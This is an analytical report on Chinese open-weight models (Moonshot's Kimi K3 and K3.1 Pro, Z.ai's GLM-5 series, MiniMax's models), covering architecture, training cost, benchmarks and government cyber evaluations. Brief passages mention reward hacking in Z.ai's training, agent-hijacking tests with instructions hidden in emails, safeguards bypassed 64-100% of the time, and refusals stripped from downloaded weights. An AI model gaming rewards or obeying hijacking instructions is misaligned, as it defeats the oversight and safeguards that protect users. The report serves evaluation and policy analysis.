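CAISI wrote that the release of K2 Thinking signalled "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector", meaning that more Chinese companies were building models at the domestic and open-weight frontiers. This supports the claim that DeepSeek was not alone, and CAISI has no interest in flattering Chinese labs. But a lab can reach both frontiers while American closed models stay well ahead. Users were also slow to adopt K2 Thinking, which after a month had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point.

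### K3 and its documentation

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Of these, 104 billion are active, about three times as many as in K2. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes two main changes to the design. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so long documents require a lot of computation. Most of K3's layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. With the other change, Attention Residuals, each layer draws selectively on the results of earlier layers, whereas most models add them all up.

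According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, 69 of the 93 layers use the attention that needs less compute, and 24 use a form of ordinary attention. The router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Keeping so many experts equally busy is difficult, and failing to do so leaves expensive chips idle. V3's training procedure shifted work towards underused experts in fixed steps. K3's procedure computes the right correction directly from the distribution of the router's scores, as genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains. Moonshot also replaced one of the functions inside the network with one that has an upper limit, again to stop numbers from growing out of control, and extended Muon to treat each attention head separately.

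Moonshot estimates that these changes, along with better data and training recipes, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. Outsiders can inspect the design but would have to train models of both kinds to check the estimate. Moonshot also reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips.

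Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised, along with the technical report and some of the software for training and running the model. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot described how it collected the training data but did not release the data, so nobody could repeat the whole process. Moonshot still published much more than Alibaba did about Qwen3.8-Max. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and the company has also been accused of distilling American models, but neither accusation is that it built K3 from another developer's weights.

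Few people can run K3 themselves, because the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price access to K3 as a discount substitute for American models.

### Moonshot's 35 benchmarks and the government cyber test

Moonshot's launch post compared K3 with American models on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out within the previous 50 days. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

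Some of the comparisons gave K3 an advantage. On SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. But Moonshot disclosed in a footnote that Fable 5's safeguards had handed requests to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot also ran K3 in its own coding software on several tests, although this probably made little difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's software and 67.3 in the software used for the official leaderboard.

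Outside testers also placed K3 close to the top. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 (59.9) and Sol (58.9) but ahead of Opus 4.8 (55.7).

The choice of tests matters more than these details. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents. According to scaling01, none tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry, and none seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

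UK AISI and CAISI published joint tests of K3's cyber skills a week after its launch, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks built around real software flaws, and a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
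| Tasks reaching full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 advanced the open-weight frontier in cyber capability, which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had previously led. Against the best American models, it did far worse than in Moonshot's own comparisons. Its zero on full code execution slightly overstates its weakness, because that is the last step of the test and K3 earned its 32% on earlier steps. It also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

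The testers called their results preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals are unlikely to explain its low scores. The simulated network had no defenders, which makes all the models look more dangerous than they would be against a company that defends its network.

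One explanation for the contrast is that Moonshot published the comparisons that suited it. Another is that K3 was near the frontier at coding and office work but had little training in finding and exploiting software flaws. If so, more training on the same base should quickly improve its cyber scores, which is what Moonshot reported three months later.

### More reinforcement learning on the same base: K3.1 Pro

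Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields at once. The parameter count did not change. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) notes one change to the network, in which sparser attention layers replace some of the full-attention layers to reduce the compute needed for long inputs. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available.

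On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95 for K3 to 61.2 for K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the share of false claims on another in-house test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reported scores of 65.7 for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A lead of a point or two on this test means little, because in the figures Stan reported from the Qwen4-Max launch, Opus 5.5 scored almost seven points lower than in Moonshot's and fell behind Kimi K3.1.

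Independent rankings disagree about how close K3.1 Pro is to the top. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites an Artificial Analysis score of 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. He considered this the best showing yet by an open-weight model against the frontier. (K3's higher score of 57.1 isn't comparable. The scale must have changed since July, because the older Fable 5 had scored 59.9.) Agent Arena ranks models by how they do on users' real tasks, based on signs such as praise, complaints and failed commands. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models there, but thirteenth overall. Its estimated advantage over the average model was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for K3, so users seem to have benefited from the extra training. The gap between second place and thirteenth suggests that K3.1 Pro, like K3, does better on benchmarks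 than in everyday use.

Cyber skills improved far more. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, and that a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so the cuts did not keep this level of skill from the public. Moonshot still places K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models. If the in-house test is a fair guide, most of K3's weakness in July came from its post-training rather than its base model.

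The cuts complicate later comparisons. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, they could switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but testers can't restore the training missing from K3.1 Pro. A cyber test of the published model will therefore understate what Moonshot can build, by nearly ten points on Moonshot's own test, and exaggerate how far the company is behind. The published version is the right one to test for estimating what a criminal could do with a free download, though someone with enough chips might train part of the missing skill back in.

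## Z.ai's GLM models, from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4

Before Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai was the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company as Zhipu AI in 2019, and it has released GLM language models since March 2021, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai was therefore training its own models about two years before Chinese labs could start from the weights of Meta's Llama, published in 2023.

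Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and says that revenue had doubled every year since 2022. By mid-July investors valued the company at $65 billion, more than 600 times that revenue. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea calls its commercial footing "completely unsustainable" and expects losses to rise as customers use agents more, because agents are expensive to run. Z.ai plans a second listing in Shanghai, and for now it needs investors to keep tolerating its losses if it is to stay near the frontier.

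### Two base models, six releases

| Model | Announced | Total / active parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355B / 32B | – |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744B / 40B | New, larger base model |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 754B / 40B | More post-training |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 753B / 40B | Inputs of up to a million tokens |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 753B / 40B | More post-training |
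| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | 750B / – | Some layers run twice; accepts images |

The small differences in total parameter count since GLM-5 probably reflect different ways of counting. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie describes GLM-5.3 as further post-training on the same base of 743 billion parameters, according to KrASIA, and Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by converting GLM-5's base model. So the five releases of 2026 seem to come from a single pretraining run, and together they are only one demonstration that Z.ai can pretrain a strong model.

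According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5*, the company pretrained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens and GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 50% more than GLM-4.5 and twice as many as DeepSeek's V3. At V3's efficiency and the chip rental price assumed for V3, that would have cost about $11 million, or a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. This estimate leaves out experiments and failed runs. It may also be off because, according to TechBriefly (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips.

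GLM-5 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek designed, but it has 73 billion more parameters than DeepSeek's V3, so it cannot be a lightly adjusted copy of that model. As with Alibaba and Moonshot, the evidence that the company can develop models independently is good, but most of it comes from the company itself.

### How Z.ai trains coding agents

The group-average method behind R1 suits coding agents less well because one attempt at a task may take far longer than another. For example, if 16 chips each run one attempt, 15 might finish in ten minutes and the last in an hour. If the training program waits for the whole group before it updates the weights, 78% of the total chip time is idle.

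*GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes an asynchronous system that avoids the wait by having some chips keep producing attempts while others update the weights. In any such system, some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so lessons drawn from them may no longer apply. Z.ai also developed new agent learning algorithms to go with the system.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with a method that learns from one attempt at a time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Because there is no average over a group of attempts to compare against, the method needs another estimate of how well the model should have done. Z.ai also splits the records of long attempts into condensed segments so the model can learn from tasks that would otherwise be too long to process.

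The practice tasks resemble an engineer's regular work. In one, the model gets a machine-learning engineer's computer and must find out why a training program has slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output is no worse. KrASIA reports that some tasks are meant to match several days' work by a senior engineer and require access to computing clusters and internal documents.

Z.ai's staff could not build enough of these environments by hand, so they had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, write the reward signals. If a grader passes every attempt, the model can learn to do nothing, so a separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable before marking any attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and counted its verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The company also looked for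 reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn the reward without doing the task.

Z.ai used decent models to help make better ones, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. Alibaba named the models it used, but the DeepLearning.AI article lists GLM-5.3's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether every model that contributed was Z.ai's own.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

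Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. It said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when all three use a similar number of tokens. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, using a compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. To check this set-up, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. As in the later joint test of Kimi K3, it switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block requests.

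To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI assumes that each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and that the model answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. If a model solves a question 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model rated 400 points higher solves it about 71% of the time (odds of 10 to 4).

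On this scale GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber skills, where GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. That agrees with the four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

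The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent. The first two rows are cyber tests, the next two are software engineering tests, and the last three are mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
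| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The mathematics tests are too easy to separate any of these models, and GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA. But on PortBench, a held-out benchmark that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 and 38 below Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes.

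Opus 4.8 led Z.ai's model by only 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but a point is worth more near the top of a scale. In terms of odds, its advantage was about 2.2 to 1 on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, so this comparison doesn't show that Z.ai trained towards the public tests. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of such training, because GPT-5.5's advantage was 1.4 to 1 on SWE-bench Verified and 5 to 1 on PortBench. Mythos Preview's advantage was 2.8 to 1 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.6 to 1 on PortBench.

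Two of the three American models had much larger leads on the private test than on the public one. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests, which suggests the weakness was not unique to Z.ai. Training towards public benchmarks would explain this pattern, but so would weakness at long tasks, since rewriting a whole program is a bigger job than fixing one bug. CAISI also capped the number of tokens a model could use, which penalises models that think at length. The margins of error on PortBench are four or five points for the weaker models, too small to explain the gaps.

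TechBriefly reports that GLM-5.1 scored 58.4 on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of Opus 4.6. But CAISI found that the newer GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which makes Z.ai's earlier claims look less impressive.

The match with GPT-5.2 needs the same caution, because a single ability score doesn't reflect how a model's strength varies by subject. GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier in mathematics and science but far behind in software and cyber skills. For long programming jobs, it is probably further behind than the overall score suggests.

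CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides new instructions for an agent in an email or document. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI's automated search for new attacks needed more time to break GLM-5.2 than to break other open-weight models, but less than it needed for the American models. Anyone who runs the weights themselves can remove the refusals.

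### GLM-5.3's coding and cyber skills

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to post-training. The scores below are Z.ai's own.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | – |
| CyberGym | – | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
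| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | – | 130 | 247 |

Outside testers confirmed much of the gain in coding. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, behind only Claude Fable 5, while GLM-5.2 was fifth. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.3 rose seven points to 60, level with Kimi K3, which has almost four times as many parameters, and three points behind Claude Opus 5. Its knowledge hardly changed, judging by GPQA Diamond, where it scored 91.7 in the DeepLearning.AI article, against CAISI's 91.4 for GLM-5.2. These results would fit with Z.ai focusing on training for long tasks and leaving the pretraining unchanged.

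The cyber scores measure two different skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it. CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw in source code and prove it by triggering an error, and GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the best American models on it. But an error is still far from a useful attack. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the CyberGym paper counted 759 crashes, from which manual review confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. ExploitBench rewards models for turning a flaw into control over the program, and GLM-5.3 scored 24 points below Mythos 5 on it.

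Independent tests give some reason to trust Z.ai's ExploitBench figures. Z.ai reported scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3, almost exactly what UK AISI and CAISI found in their joint test. An earlier CAISI assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4. Z.ai may still have inflated its new model's score, but the inflation would have to be large to account for the whole 30-point gain.

Z.ai calls these skills "emergent", meaning that they were a by-product of training for software engineering. But DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai deliberately added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, so the skills were only partly a by-product. Z.ai did not intend to more than double the model's score for building exploits, though. If a lab can gain that much by accident, other labs with good coding agents may well do the same. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro made a similar jump two months later.

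#### Independent cyber tests

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, looked at how often models achieve a control-flow hijack, which means making a program run instructions of the attacker's choosing. They used 100 randomly selected tasks from an internal benchmark. Willison quotes the results:

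| Model | Trials with a full control-flow hijack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |

The numbers are small and each task was tried only once, so a difference between four successes and six could easily be due to chance, and even four against none would not be conclusive. Anthropic had also predicted that such skills would spread, so it was not a neutral tester.

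Other tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 has strong cyber capabilities, though. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but behind those of the leading closed models.

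#### The two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model and Z.ai could strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen in Reuters, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. It also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects to argue that the model helps defenders.

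After a breach involving OpenAI's models, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards prevented American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The delay could do little lasting good. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did to the model once the weights were public, so restricting functions to verified users works only until then. By September Z.ai had released the weights, under its own licence rather than the permissive MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2. In Fasano and colleagues' simulations, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

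### GLM-5.4 runs some of its layers twice

An ordinary language model runs each layer once per token, but a looped transformer runs some of its layers several times with the same weights. Each pass starts from the result of the one before. This adds computation per token without making the model file bigger.

Applying the same rule repeatedly can improve an answer. For example, you can approximate the square root of 2 if you start with *x* = 1 and keep replacing *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. The first pass gives 1.5 and the second 1.417, close to the true value of 1.414. Z.ai is betting that long chains of reasoning and large software projects need this kind of refinement more than they need additional stored knowledge.

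*GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) explains how Z.ai made GLM-5.4 a looped model, one that runs some of its layers more than once. Looping goes back at least to 2018, but looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones trained on the same budget. Z.ai therefore took GLM-5's finished base model and converted it by further training. The first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and the last 24 run once. Each token goes through 106 layers' worth of processing in a 78-layer model, 36% more than if every layer ran once.

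The conversion caused two main problems. When the second pass overwrote the result of the first, the numbers inside the network grew, and the later layers received inputs unlike those in training. Z.ai added a gate that sets, for each token and each pass, how much of the change to keep. After training, the first pass makes small changes, except on harder tokens, and the gate keeps the second pass's change in full.

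The other problem was memory. A model stores information about earlier tokens so that it can refer back to them, and a simple loop would need a second store of the same size. GLM-5.4's second pass instead reuses the entries that the first pass selected and adds a small store covering only the latest 128 tokens, which saves a large amount of memory on inputs of a million tokens.

Z.ai compared versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the loop. The looped version did better on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from about three points on a test of following instructions to 11 on the 2025 AIME, where the score rose from 19.2 to 30.4. The looped version also produced 2% to 15% fewer tokens, perhaps because some of the reasoning had moved from the text into the extra pass. It received about 10% more training computation, which may account for part of the gain. Maier also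 points out that a large improvement on a weak model doesn't guarantee one at 750 billion parameters.

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4's intelligence is comparable to that of models with two to three trillion parameters, but its announcement included no benchmark scores for the model. GLM-5.3 had already tied with the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in August without any loop, so the claim is less bold than it sounds. Z.ai's documentation reports that GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of comparisons with GLM-5.3 and lost 23.1%, but doesn't describe the tasks or identify who judged them. Z.ai also admits that the model is prone to "marathon thinking", or overly long stretches of reflection and self-correction. In one early outside coding test, it took about four times as long as a competitor.

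Willison (2026) notes in *GLM-5.4* that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released its own looped model three days before Z.ai's announcement. That is far too little time to copy the design and train a model with it, so Z.ai was trying the idea at the same time as an American lab, though both may have drawn on earlier papers.

Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got GLM-5.4 first, and other developers could buy access from 2 December at the same price as GLM-5.3, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Z.ai says it will publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening". It gave no date at launch, whereas it had promised GLM-5.3's weights in about two weeks.

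## MiniMax's models and its changes of architecture

In January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the Shanghai company MiniMax published a large model that used, in most of its layers, a kind of attention no leading open-weight model had adopted. MiniMax dropped that design nine months later, then introduced a different one of its own in 2026.

MiniMax was founded in late 2021 and released its first text model in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, according to *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (范, 2026). It also makes speech, video and music models. It listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Z.ai, and its market value later peaked at more than HK$410 billion. Caixin reported in *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) that by 20 October the shares had fallen to their lowest price since the listing.

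| Model | Released | Total / active parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456B / 45.9B | Lightning, with ordinary attention in every eighth layer |
| M1 | June 2025 | 456B / 45.9B | Same |
| M2 | October 2025 | 230B / 9.8B | Ordinary |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 230B / 9.8B | Ordinary |
| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 230B / 9.8B | Ordinary |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | 428B / 23B | Sparse |
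| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | – | – |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2.74T / 66B | Sparse, second version |

The dates for M2.5 and M2.7 come from SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7 inference benchmarks*.

### Lightning attention

In ordinary attention, each earlier token has a value vector that carries the information to pass on, and the softmax shares set how much each vector contributes to the result. Each query is compared with the keys of all earlier tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one ten times as long needs about 50 million, a hundred times as many.

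Linear attention leaves out the softmax, which allows a shortcut. Suppose two earlier tokens have keys 2 and 3 and values 5 and 7, and the current query is 4 (single numbers standing in for vectors). The direct calculation is (4 × 2) × 5 + (4 × 3) × 7 = 124. But 4 × (2 × 5 + 3 × 7) is also 124, and the part in brackets doesn't depend on the query. The model can therefore keep a running total of key times value and multiply each new query by it, without going back to the earlier tokens. This doesn't work with softmax, which applies an exponential to each query–key product separately.

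With real vectors, the running total is a grid of 128 × 128 numbers for each attention head, however long the text gets, so ten times the text takes only ten times the work. Updating the total one token at a time is slow on AI chips, which are good at doing many operations at once. Lightning attention, which members of MiniMax's team had proposed earlier, speeds this up by cutting the text into blocks. It compares tokens directly within each block and uses the running total for all the text before that block.

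The fixed-size total that lightning attention keeps can't preserve every detail of a long text. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports that models with only lightning attention did about as well as ordinary ones on most tests but were poor at finding a fact hidden in a long document. MiniMax therefore put one layer of ordinary attention after every seven lightning layers. In a trial with one billion parameters, this hybrid scored 95.7 on the retrieval test, while a hybrid that replaced the lightning layers with ones that looked back at only the latest 1,024 tokens scored 53.9.

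The paper also gives formulas for the compute of the whole network, including the parts that attention doesn't affect. Compute per token is roughly proportional to 1 + *n*/6*d* with ordinary attention and 1 + *n*/48*d* in the hybrid, where *n* is the length of the text and *d* is the size of the vector that represents a token, 6,144 in this model. If a text grows from 100,000 tokens to a million, the total compute rises:

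- 76-fold with ordinary attention
- 33-fold in the hybrid
- 10-fold with lightning attention alone.

At a million tokens the hybrid needs about a sixth of the compute of an ordinary model. At 8,000 tokens it saves only about 15%. (These are approximations, because the formulas assume a model without experts.)

MiniMax trained MiniMax-01 on a cluster that varied between 1,500 and 2,500 Nvidia H800s. No leading open-weight model used linear attention, so MiniMax had no obvious set of weights to start from. MiniMax-01 is therefore better evidence of independent capability than another model in the style of DeepSeek-V3 would have been.

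### M1's reinforcement learning and what it cost

Reasoning models write very long texts before they answer, so they should benefit most from an architecture that needs less compute for long texts. MiniMax made M1 by training MiniMax-01 further for reasoning, and it calculates that M1 needs about a quarter of R1's compute to write 100,000 tokens.

The group-average method that DeepSeek used for R1 worked badly on this model. MiniMax used each batch of answers for 16 rounds of updates, which changed the probability of each token in those answers. The method stops learning from a token in a good answer once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a limit. If the limit is 1.2, a common word that goes from 90% to 95% has a ratio of 1.06 and stays in, but "Wait" might go from 1% to 2%, a ratio of 2, and drop out. Words such as "Wait" and "However" often mark the points where a model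 reconsiders, which this training should encourage.

MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, keeps tokens over the limit but caps the ratio, which limits their weight. In a test on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, CISPO matched the rival method DAPO on the 2024 AIME in half the training steps.

According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about $2 per chip-hour, the rate that DeepSeek assumed for V3. But the figure covers only this stage. MiniMax had first trained MiniMax-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At V3's efficiency and the same rental rate, that would have cost about $3.4 million, six times as much as the reinforcement learning. Neither figure includes the original pretraining of MiniMax-01 or any failed experiments.

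The unusual design also caused a problem during training. The software that generated M1's answers and the software that trained it computed noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, and the model stopped improving. MiniMax traced the error to the output layer and fixed it by using more precise numbers there. The company had not seen this problem in smaller models with ordinary attention.

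M1's results, all measured by MiniMax, were good for an open-weight model in mid-2025. It scored 86.0 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8 for the original R1 and 91.4 for the updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May. On a test of finding details in 128,000 tokens of text, it scored 73.4, well above the updated R1's 51.5 and close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 76.8.

Other companies' models may have contributed a little to M1. For open-ended tasks, MiniMax graded M1 against reference answers selected from the outputs of "various internal and external models". Anthropic has since accused MiniMax of distilling Claude models on a large scale.

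### Why M2 went back to ordinary attention

M2, released in October 2025, uses ordinary attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as ordinary attention on the standard benchmarks of 2024, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model must combine several facts from different places. MiniMax devised tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match ordinary attention, but couldn't tell whether the tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Finding out would have used much of the compute that the hybrid was supposed to save.

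Software was the other obstacle. Linear attention in theory needs less compute than full attention from a few thousand tokens onward, but it was more sensitive to rounding errors and still lacked good ways to reuse work on text that a model has already processed, which matters a lot in long conversations.

MiniMax also tried converting some of M2's layers to attend only to recent tokens. The technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), shows that this did not hurt scores on retrieval tests at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the score on one of them fell from 90 to 72. Sun's explanation is that a model learns how to look things up early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change this. If so, the experiment is mostly evidence against converting a finished model and shows less about models that have limited attention from the start.

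Outsiders took the reversal seriously. Scholak (2025), whose team was betting on hybrids, wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that the first instinct on hearing such news from a major lab is "to listen (and cry)". Yet Moonshot's K3, which also relies mostly on fixed-size summaries, later reached the top of the open-weight rankings. K3 has about three layers that use these summaries for each ordinary layer, where MiniMax had seven, and Moonshot had another nine months to work on the software. MiniMax's difficulties probably came more from its particular version and the tools of the time than from linear attention in general.

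M2's experts are also arranged more conventionally. MiniMax-01 had 32 large experts per layer and used two for each token, whereas M2 has 256 small ones and uses eight, as V3 does. MiniMax had tested this change on a small model, whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 19.6 to 24.1. Pretraining M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb, roughly half as many as V3 took.

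DeepLearning.AI's *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reports that the conventional model scored 61 on the then-current Artificial Analysis index, a record for open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57 and Kimi K2 scored 50. The conventional model used about a fifth as many active parameters as M1.

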